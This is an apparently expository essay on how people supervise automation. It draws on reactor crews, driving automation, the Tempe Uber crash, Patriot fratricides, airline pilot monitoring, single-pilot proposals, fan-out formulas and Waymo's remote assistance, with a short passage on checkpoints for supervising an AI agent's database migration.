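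Skraaning and Jamieson are less convincing on awareness. Operators filled in the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, and the researchers scored whether they agreed with experts about which readings had mattered. Endsley objected that by then a crew may have worked out what had happened. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the failure kept recurring, so the operators were not recalling an isolated event. They add that the questionnaire was inspired by an earlier measure, based on eye movements, that correlated with an established test of awareness in two studies. That supports the earlier measure more than the questionnaire. The reported rise in awareness probably shows that crews with more automation understood which readings mattered, which is useful but doesn't establish that they knew the plant's state from minute to minute.

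The objection about the valve is partly a dispute over what "failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that, for the person in the control room, automation that cannot proceed has failed, whichever component is responsible. They are right that such cases are common in practice and that laboratory researchers neglect them. But a procedure that visibly stops gives the crew a strong hint that something is wrong, so we can learn little from these cases about automation that carries on and does the wrong thing.

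### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use licensed operators and measure the same task when the automation works and when it fails, both by stopping and by recommending a wrong step without warning. It would compare systems that only analyse information with systems that select the action, because the meta-analysis found the worst effects when automation moved from one to the other. Researchers would ask operators for the current values of important readings during the task, or track where operators looked if questions would disrupt it.

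Each crew's first failure should also be unexpected. People often miss a first failure and do better at later ones, so an experiment with four faults in a row mostly measures people who already expect a fault. Skraaning and Jamieson report an opposite problem raised by Shayne Loft, a psychologist who commented on the dispute. Laboratory participants usually see failures at random, while experienced operators learn when a system is likely to fail. Random failures may therefore make professionals look worse than they are.

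If performance after the silent failure gets clearly worse as automation increases, the lumberjack model holds for experts too. If it doesn't, the researchers need to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter, and they should decide what counts as too small before they start. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 34 crews in a simple paired design. Few plants have that many, so researchers would probably have to run the same scenario at several simulators and combine the data.

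For now, the evidence supports only limited conclusions. People with little experience of a task tend to recover worse when the automation stops if it had been doing more of the work. Trained crews following written procedures may avoid much of this effect, at least when they can see that the automation has stopped.

### The driver who only supervises

Car drivers resemble the students more than the reactor crews, because they have no colleagues beside them to cross-check them and few have been trained to supervise automation.

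Under partial automation (Level 2 in the standard classification), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road for trouble the whole time and may have to act without warning. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car monitors the road within certain limits, such as motorway driving in good weather. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals, so the car must detect trouble early enough for the driver to get ready.

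Partial automation requires drivers to keep watch for long periods, which Mackworth and Parasuraman's group found people do badly. Conditional automation removes the long watch but creates the out-of-the-loop problem by design, since a driver reading email has no current picture of the traffic. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers using either system had poorer situation awareness than manual drivers when they were doing other tasks. It also noted that a driver using adaptive cruise control, which only keeps speed and distance, still has to attend to the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver do something else.

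In simulators, drivers typically take back control about two to three seconds after an urgent request. Without time pressure, some take more than 20 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 90 metres in three seconds and 600 metres in 20. These times are a poor measure of how well drivers take over, because a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. They are also measured from the request, so they don't apply when a partly automated car fails to detect an obstacle. In that case the car makes no request, and the driver has to notice the danger first.

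Research on partial automation is less uniform than the theory would suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis prompted by disagreement among earlier studies. Some found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some reported a marked increase in glances away from the road, but the overall evidence on this was also mixed.

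Driving experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Kanaan and Donmez, who reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and found that many used similar takeover scenarios. Only two tested what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor that gives wrong data to an otherwise working system.

Workload and glances are only indirect evidence about safety. A direct test would compare crashes per kilometre with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road. If the roads differed, partial automation would look safer than it is, because drivers mostly use it on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre even without it.

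### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless hard braking, and relied on the operator to step in. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it struck Herzberg. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

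Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other monitored the system on a computer and recorded events. Uber then removed the second person and had the remaining operator record events as well.

The change made conditions much more like those in the complacency experiment. One person now spent hours watching a system that usually worked, with another task to attend to and nobody to notice if she stopped looking. We can't know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, since that person's main duty was the computer, but a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder to watch a phone unnoticed. The investigators, who were not deciding legal responsibility, concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber had contributed by overseeing its operators poorly and lacking safeguards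 against complacency.

Even a perfectly attentive operator would have needed to decide that the car was not going to react. For the first few seconds, a car that will brake late looks just like one that will brake on time. An operator who waits to be sure may have no time left to intervene, but intervening early will often interrupt a test unnecessarily.

### Patriot, 2003

The operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had even less time. Patriot tracks airborne objects, classifies them and can launch missiles at those it identifies as threats. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that crews used it against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. The operators could override the system, but it could launch without their approval.

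The Patriot missile system worked well against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, but in 2003 Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley and colleagues attribute the system's attacks on friendly aircraft to its software misclassifying them.

They described the operator's job in terms of the two problems Bainbridge had identified, loss of awareness and loss of skill. Automation had turned people who used to run engagements into supervisors, and the Army did not understand well what the new role involved or how to train for it. They did not recommend returning to manual control, because threats approached too fast and the battle was too complex for people to manage without automatic processing. Removing the automation would have meant missing real missiles.

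Better vigilance would not have been enough here, because an air defence operator learns about a distant aircraft largely from the system that has classified it. Even an attentive operator may see a wrong label and have no reason to doubt it. Mackworth's participants, by contrast, could see the double step for themselves, and a driver can look through the windscreen. An air defence operator needs evidence about the aircraft from a source other than the classifier, and enough time to compare it with the label before the missile launches.

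## What do crews show about dividing doing from watching?

Uber removed the second operator from its test cars a few months before the Tempe crash. Airlines still use two pilots, and they divide the work so that one flies while the other checks. Airline accident reports and cockpit observations are some of the best evidence of how well a person can watch someone else work when that is their assigned job.

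### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

On every airline flight, one pilot is the *pilot flying* and the other is the *pilot monitoring*. The pilot flying handles the controls or, for most of the trip, sets the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually works the radio, reads the checklists, calls out heights and speeds, and compares what the aircraft is doing with what the crew intended. Airlines used to call this person the "non-flying pilot", which didn't mention the main duty of monitoring.

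The captain commands every flight, but captains and first officers usually swap the roles of flying and watching from one flight to the next, so each spends about half of their flights watching. When the autopilot is on, the pilot flying is already a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, and the other pilot supervises both that pilot and the autopilot.

A challenge often starts with a callout, a short standard phrase that states a fact, such as "one thousand to go" when the aircraft is a thousand feet from the altitude where it should level off. Callouts matter most on the approach to landing. Airline procedures name heights, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the speed, the rate of descent and the position of the flaps and wheels must be within stated limits. If they aren't, the approach is "unstabilised" and the pilot flying should go around, which means climbing away and trying again.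 The monitoring pilot can therefore say that the speed is 15 knots too high, rather than having to argue that the approach feels wrong.

Many airlines teach the monitoring pilot to repeat a challenge if the pilot flying doesn't answer, and to take over after a second silence, because the pilot flying may have passed out. To transfer control, one pilot says "I have control", and the other answers "you have control" and lets go. Without this exchange, both might steer at once, or each might assume that the other was steering.

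### Thirty-seven accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had found that the crew's actions caused or contributed to the outcome. It identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 19 accidents, such a failure followed the last error that the Board considered a cause, often when the crew had its final chance to avoid the crash.

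These figures help show which errors get past a monitor, but we can't use them to work out how often monitoring fails, because an error that a colleague catches seldom leads to a major investigation. The shares below are minimums, since the records didn't always show whether anyone had spoken up.

| Type of error | Errors | Known to be unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
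| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Navigation | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Operating engines and other systems | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Managing the crew's tasks | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Crews left bad decisions unchallenged far more often than slips in procedure. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act. Captains who were flying failed to go around 16 times, in ten accidents. The NTSB suggested that a first officer might stay silent because a missing action doesn't draw attention, there may be no particular moment when it becomes an error, and the captain might still be about to act. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's authority. The cockpit recordings didn't show whether the silent pilots had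 missed the errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. The difference matters because better displays would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. But captains often keep bad-weather flights for themselves and normally steer on the ground, so the investigators set aside 22 accidents in which such a reason might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains flew half of all comparable flights, they would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance about once in 270 samples.

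The NTSB still declined to draw a conclusion, probably rightly, because captains may also choose to fly when a flight worries them for reasons that no record shows. The other explanation is that a crew is weaker when the captain flies, because the person with the final say is busy and the junior pilot has to correct them. The Board cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring.

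In 7 of the 16 accidents with usable data, the two pilots were also flying together for the first time. At four airlines that supplied figures for comparison, such flights made up an estimated 3% to 11% of all flights.

### Sixty ordinary flights

It takes an observer in the cockpit to measure how often monitoring works when nothing goes badly wrong. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 normal flights at three airlines from the spare seat. He counted every deviation from written procedures, however small, and found 899, or about 15 per flight.

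The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of the errors. The share was 35% for errors in the main flying procedures, 14% for checklist errors and 6% for monitoring errors. The share for monitoring errors was probably lowest because nobody in the cockpit is assigned to check whether the monitoring is being done.

The 18% figure is less bad than it sounds. A single airline's checklists could contain almost 200 items, and the crews performed the vast majority correctly. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence. Pilots also have good reasons to let a trivial slip pass, because commenting on everything soon makes the cockpit unpleasant. Other researchers, who probably recorded fewer minor slips, reported that crews caught 36% of errors on ordinary flights and 63% in a simulator. However, 9% of the deviations in the sample led to an undesired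 state, such as a wrong speed or heading. On 11 unstabilised approaches, the monitoring pilot left out required callouts, and eight were still unstabilised after the last check height.

Pilots sometimes used checklists in ways that no longer checked their work. On certain checklists, a pilot should first set the switches from memory and then read the list to confirm them. In 48 cases, pilots instead set each switch as they read its item, so they never used the list to confirm the settings. A colleague caught this once. Pilots also answered checklist items without looking at the instrument. To an observer, a crew that does this seems to be doing the work and checking it, when it is only doing the work.

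Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that first officers need more encouragement to speak up. That is plausible, but captains also tend to have more experience, and first officers may make different slips when they fly, some of them easier to spot. Comparing how captains and first officers respond to the same scripted errors in a simulator would separate these explanations.

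### The monitored approach

If captains are better monitors and make quicker decisions with their hands free, an airline could have the captain watch when the risk is greatest. The monitored approach does this for landings in poor visibility. British Airways is among the airlines that have used it. In outline:

1. The first officer flies the approach on instruments, normally through the autopilot, while the captain monitors.
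2. As the aircraft nears the decision height, the lowest point to which it may descend before someone sees the runway or its lights, the captain starts to look outside.
3. If the captain sees enough to land, he or she says so, takes control and lands.
4. If the captain has said nothing by the decision height, the first officer goes around.

The last step is the cleverest because it changes what happens when both pilots hesitate. The aircraft climbs back up, whereas in a conventional approach flown by the captain it would keep descending. In Baum and Laux's terms, the airline has replaced an override with an approval gate, at the point where the captains in the NTSB's accidents so often failed to act. The first officer also never has to look up, which avoids the awkward switch from reading instruments to judging distances through a wet windscreen.

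The main objection is that a pilot who hasn't been flying must take the controls without having felt how the aircraft is responding to the wind. At a typical decision height of 200 feet and a normal rate of descent, the aircraft is then about 17 seconds from the runway. First officers also lose practice at landing in poor weather, which they will need as captains. Both objections are weaker where the autopilot can land the aircraft itself.

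In Dismukes and Berman's data, about 88 of every 100 deviations go uncaught when the first officer is monitoring, against about 72 when the captain is. First officers could therefore make roughly 22% more deviations when flying than captains do before the advantage of having the captain monitor disappeared. This rough estimate assumes that all deviations are equally serious and that the catch rates would hold for approaches in fog. It is a reason to run a trial, but it can't replace a comparison of landings by crews who use the procedure and crews who don't.

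### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft makers have asked whether the second pilot is needed for the whole flight. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Under *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly alone from take-off to landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to find out whether either could be as safe as a crew of two.

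*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) deals with the first proposal. The researchers listed situations that two-pilot crews handle today, from a routine change of course to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier studies, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on fatigue and waking and the other on failures in flight. In the experiments, a pilot left the cockpit for about two and a half hours.

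The researchers found cross-checking the hardest function to replace. A computer can check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who checks decisions. In the simulator, one pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew noticed the mistake only when the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. A pilot alone has to check their own reasoning, and is likely to miss the same faulty assumption again.

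A second pilot also notices when the first is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation, crew members took 90 seconds on average to recognise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A pilot can see closed eyes, sweat or an illogical action, and can ask a question. No instrument the researchers examined could detect all of this. Sensors triggered by a wrong input would also be little help during cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time. One proposal was for cabin crew to look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot were equally likely to fall ill at any moment, the average wait for the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as a colleague took. A brief visit might also miss a subtle problem.

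Being alone may make the problem more likely. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also reported being bored throughout, in a situation similar to that of Mackworth's volunteers watching their clock.

The sleeping pilot is a poor backup. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. A procedure could forbid the woken pilot to touch the controls or join in decisions until it passes, but most participants found such a rule hard to follow, and a captain would probably struggle to stay out of an emergency. Sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

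The experiments gave less cause for concern than the analysis. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operation. This is weak reassurance, because few crews took part and the rested pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The pilots also said it was hard to come together as a crew again.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for solo cruising. They did not conclude that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so the researchers could not judge them. But a regulator reasonably expects whoever wants to remove a safeguard to prove that it isn't needed.

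### One pilot throughout

The case against flying alone for the whole trip is stronger. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. There were 32 cases in charter and similar flying, with 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, since a lone pilot who fell ill, recovered and landed may have left no record, but 51 recoveries in 51 cases is still impressive.

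Milder trouble is much more common. Pilots in the survey had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about one ten-hour flight in 50. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers appear to include plain exhaustion, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

If an aircraft's only pilot collapses close to the ground, there is no time to wait for help. The aircraft would have to detect the collapse almost at once and complete the take-off or landing by itself, including choosing an airport. An aircraft that can do this hardly needs a pilot for normal flying. The safeguard would therefore make the pilot's task harder, because the pilot would mainly monitor and occasionally have to make sudden decisions, the job Bainbridge thought people were least suited to.

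A ground operator could take over some of the second pilot's work. If each operator served one aircraft for the whole flight, the airline would save nothing and communication would get harder. If each watched several aircraft, the operators too would face long dull periods and sudden emergencies, and the arrangement would depend on a secure radio link.

### What regulators have done since

In January 2025, before the reports appeared, EASA postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the reports, it made the question part of its work on a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert) reports that such technology must first prove beneficial in normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible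 because, while the second pilot is still there, an airline can count how often the system catches what that pilot catches, and a miss need not cause harm.

The rulemaking task remains open. EASA's stated aim is still a framework for one pilot at the controls during cruise, with safety at least equal to today's. European rules currently require two pilots at their stations on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA is also preparing requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

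Manufacturers have less reason to hurry without a regulator's support. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that projects such as Dragonfly, Airbus's advanced flight automation programme, may stay at the research stage for some years.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further in September 2026 and ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Citation private jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. The breaches make it hard to say how safe the flights would have been if operators had complied. They also suggest that a regulator who replaces a second person with a list of conditions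 has to consider how many operators will follow it.

### The supervisor and the adviser in a reactor control room

In American reactor crews, rank determines who operates the controls and who watches, whereas pilots take turns. While a reactor is running, long-standing federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator in the control room. The senior operator directs the crew and, by established practice, doesn't touch the controls, because someone working at one panel can't keep track of the rest of the plant.

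Having supervisors watch the crew did not save the reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the panel suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The crew believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The supervisors worked from the same readings and made the same mistake. A supervisor who had come in for the next shift helped identify the leak, and the crew closed a backup valve more than two hours after the accident began.

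The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring a *shift technical advisor*, who had an engineering or science degree, or equivalent training, and had studied how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor assessed what was happening and advised the shift supervisor, but had no part in operating the plant. In effect, the NRC tried to give every shift a fresh view like the incoming supervisor's.

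A detached adviser who has never run the plant may struggle to persuade a supervisor with 20 years' experience, and one with nothing to do for months has the same trouble staying alert as any other monitor. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to combine the adviser's post with that of a senior operator. This gave the adviser authority and a regular job, but removed some of the detachment that had justified the post.

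In October 2024, the NRC proposed a version of Part 53, its rules for new reactors, that made neither role a universal requirement. Instead of a separate advisor, the crew would need access to engineering expertise. A plant's owner would propose the size and composition of the crew and justify them with analysis and tests. For reactors that can get through an accident without human action, a single class of operator would replace the division between operators and senior operators. The reasoning is that a plant that needs less intervention needs fewer people ready to intervene. This is convincing as far as the safety analysis is complete, but the crew at Three Mile Island misunderstood a situation that their training had not prepared them for.

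Spacecraft designers have kept the crew's authority more firmly. Under NASA's human-rating requirements, which a vehicle must meet before it carries people, the crew must be able to override higher-level software by hand, unless doing so would itself cause a catastrophe. The exception allows for moments, such as a violent failure during launch, when handing control to a person could be more dangerous than leaving it with the software.

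### When a machine does the flying

Much of the cockpit's method would also work if software were at the controls. Suppose an AI agent moves a company's customer records to a new database overnight while an engineer supervises. The company can set points at which the engineer compares the number of records in the two databases and checks a sample, as pilots check speed at 500 feet. It can write down beforehand how large a mismatch is acceptable, so the engineer doesn't have to decide at three in the morning. It can also borrow the default of the monitored approach, so that the agent doesn't delete the old records until the engineer confirms that they match the new ones.

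An engineer whose agent moves all the records lacks the recent experience of the job that every monitoring pilot has. A first officer who watches the captain land today may land the same aircraft tomorrow. Swapping roles gives pilots the hands-on practice that Bainbridge wanted for operators, without any special arrangement.

Shared training also helps pilots to recognise trouble, because a pilot knows what a competent colleague would do next and can notice an odd action. When an agent takes an unusual route, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether it has found a better one or misunderstood the task. Its log also has no equivalent of the visible signs of fatigue, such as a drooping eyelid, that a pilot can notice in a colleague. However, two people with the same training may believe the same wrong thing, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. A second checker therefore adds less when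 the two often make mistakes together.

Rank would work differently with an agent, which can't take offence or write a bad report. A supervisor might therefore challenge it more freely than the junior pilots challenged their captains. But the supervisor might challenge it less if it is usually right and its explanations sound confident. Researchers could measure this by planting the same errors in work that some supervisors think comes from a senior colleague and others think comes from software.

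One pilot can take over from the other within seconds because both fly at the same speed and with the same instruments. Taking over from a software agent is harder, because no engineer could pick up a task in which the agent is changing thousands of records a minute. It is also easier in one respect, because a crew has to keep the aircraft flying during a handover, while an engineer can often stop the agent and spend an hour finding out what it has done, provided that the half-finished work does no harm in the meantime.

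## How many machines can one person supervise?

An engineer who can spend an hour finding out what an agent has done probably supervises only that agent. Employers usually want one person to supervise several machines, because a separate remote supervisor for every driverless taxi, or a separate ground operator for every airliner, would save no wages. Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can supervise at once *fan-out*. Their simple formula for it tends to give numbers that are too high.

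### The formula

*Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person takes to deal with the machine once it needs help, including working out what is wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. During those 20 minutes the person can help ten other robots, and then it is the first robot's turn again. That makes eleven:

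N = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 20 / 2 + 1 = 11

Each robot needs two minutes of one person's time in every 22-minute cycle, so eleven robots take up all of that person's time.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reached the same result from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes. Here the share is 2 / (2 + 20), or one eleventh, and fan-out is one divided by that share, or 11. When someone drives an ordinary car, neglect time is close to zero, so the car takes nearly all of the driver's attention and the fan-out is one.

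The answer depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person can then supervise more robots, but the fleet may get less done. Making the robot more capable doesn't always help either. Olsen and Goodrich imagined one that could reason by itself for long periods, but only after the user had described the world to it in formal logic. Writing that description could easily take more time than the robot's independence saved.

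### Robot races

Dan Olsen and another colleague, Wood, tested the idea in 2004. In *Fan-out*, they had people search simulated mazes for ten targets with 18 robots. The first participants were paid for their time, and some made little effort, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes for groups of eight. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

The simple robot stopped at the first obstacle, the bouncing robot tried to get round it, and the planning robot looked a short distance ahead and chose a path.

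| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort, 35% obstacles | Effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Nobody can observe interaction time directly, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood therefore calculated the "effort" in the table by dividing the average time a robot kept moving after a command by the fan-out. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula holds, effort should be about the same for each. The differences were not statistically significant, but this is fairly weak support, because a test with eight people in each race could have missed a real difference. The formula also fitted less well at the bottom of the range. When the simple robots moved at top speed, fan-out fell to 0.89, so people couldn't keep even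 one robot going all the time, and the effort per robot changed too.

Earlier in the same project, researchers tried to measure neglect time in advance by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long, because people redirected the robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or didn't trust it and gave it shorter errands. A developer who relies on such a test will probably overestimate how long a supervisor will leave a machine alone.

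### Waiting and not noticing

The formula assumes that help arrives the moment a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

N = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine waits either because the person is busy with another one or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Waiting time excludes the time a person takes to get their bearings after switching machines, which Cummings and Mitchell counted as part of interaction time and couldn't measure separately.

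If the delivery robot waits one minute in a queue and three minutes unnoticed, the formula becomes 20 / (2 + 4) + 1, and fan-out drops from eleven to about four.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most with some military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The software gave three people a plain table of the schedule and three a graphical timeline. For another three, it also recommended ways to relieve busy periods. For the last three, it armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

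On average, people took 82 seconds to deal with a drone once they had selected it. Drones spent 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds unnoticed. Including the delays in the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% with the veto system and by as much as 67% with the others. The people whose software made recommendations did surprisingly badly in the busier sessions. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

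The exact percentages are not very reliable because they come from three people per system in a simulation that ran several times faster than a real mission. The researchers also recorded a drone as unnoticed whenever it needed attention and the person was doing nothing on screen, so someone silently thinking about the problem would have counted as unaware of it. But drones spent so much more time recorded as unnoticed than queueing that not noticing probably mattered more, even if people spent some of that time thinking.

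The corrected formula is also no longer a time budget. It counts the delay before a person notices a stranded drone as time used up, even though the person could in principle be helping another drone during that delay. This gives a more cautious limit. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula only as an upper bound.

### Ten requests at once

Averages don't show how long machines wait when several need help at once. If ten robots stop at the same moment and each needs two minutes of help, the supervisor reaches the first immediately and the last after 18 minutes. The mean wait is nine minutes.

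Clusters also form by chance. Suppose running times and helping times vary at random around the averages of 20 and two minutes, and that each robot stops independently of the others. The standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) then gives these results for one person:

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59% | 1.7 minutes |
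| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes |

The simple formula recommends eleven robots per person. With eleven, a robot waits for help more than twice as long as the help takes, even though the person is idle 16% of the time. Seven would be safer. It would also keep the person busy less than 70% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse above that level.

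The corrected formula is awkward to use because these waits depend on how many robots are running. Waits measured with eleven robots give a fan-out of about four, while waits measured with seven give about six. A company using the formula should therefore measure waits with roughly as many robots as it plans to run.

When a queue forms, someone has to decide which machine gets help first. Olsen and Goodrich considered three ways of doing this. The software can present each machine in turn, which takes the person no effort but may leave an urgent case until last. It can show all of them and let the person choose, which takes longer as the fleet grows. Or it can rank them by apparent need, but the ranking will be unreliable if need is measured badly. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list when the best decision is to abandon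 it.

### Advising a car and driving it

Driverless taxi companies run the largest everyday test of these ideas. Their remote staff can help a car in two ways. An adviser answers a question or approves a route, while the car's software keeps steering and braking and may reject the advice. A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link.

Remote driving has a fan-out of one, for the same reason as ordinary driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office and based on an inquiry into seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a signal delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

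At most companies in the industry, remote staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely, and that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. At Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, agents don't steer or drive either, although a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

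An adviser can still cause an accident. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but software can reject bad advice only if it has some other way of detecting the error, and it often requests help because it cannot reliably interpret the scene.

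### Forty-three cars per person

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. If a typical request took two minutes, then by the basic formula one agent could supervise that many cars only if each could go 84 minutes between requests.

The ratio is not quite a fan-out, because some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging and some of the 70 agents belong to the incident team. The agents also share a queue of requests from the whole fleet, rather than each watching 43 cars. This shortens the waits, because a car has to wait only when every agent is busy.

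None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff intervene, but Waymo's own figures give an upper limit for its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. This leaves at most 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, even if the agents are never idle and do nothing else. If a request takes 30 seconds, there can't be more than three or four per ride on average. Agents therefore can't be constantly guiding every car. The true number of requests could be far below this limit, so the calculation doesn't show how independent the cars are.

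Response times are harder to find. Markey asked how long it takes for a person to begin helping after a car requests it, but the figures his office published are signal delays, mostly between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office treated the difference as a safety risk, which would be reasonable for remote driving. For advice, the wait for a free agent probably matters much more, since a two-minute wait is 480 times as long as the signal delay from the Philippines.

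### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

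Waymo didn't say how long the queue was, but suppose 700 cars request help within a few seconds and each of 70 agents needs 30 seconds per answer. The last cars would wait four and a half minutes for an agent. If the same 700 requests were spread evenly over an hour, an average of just under six agents would be busy. A shared queue can therefore absorb requests that overlap by chance, but it backs up when a single event makes all the cars send the same request at once.

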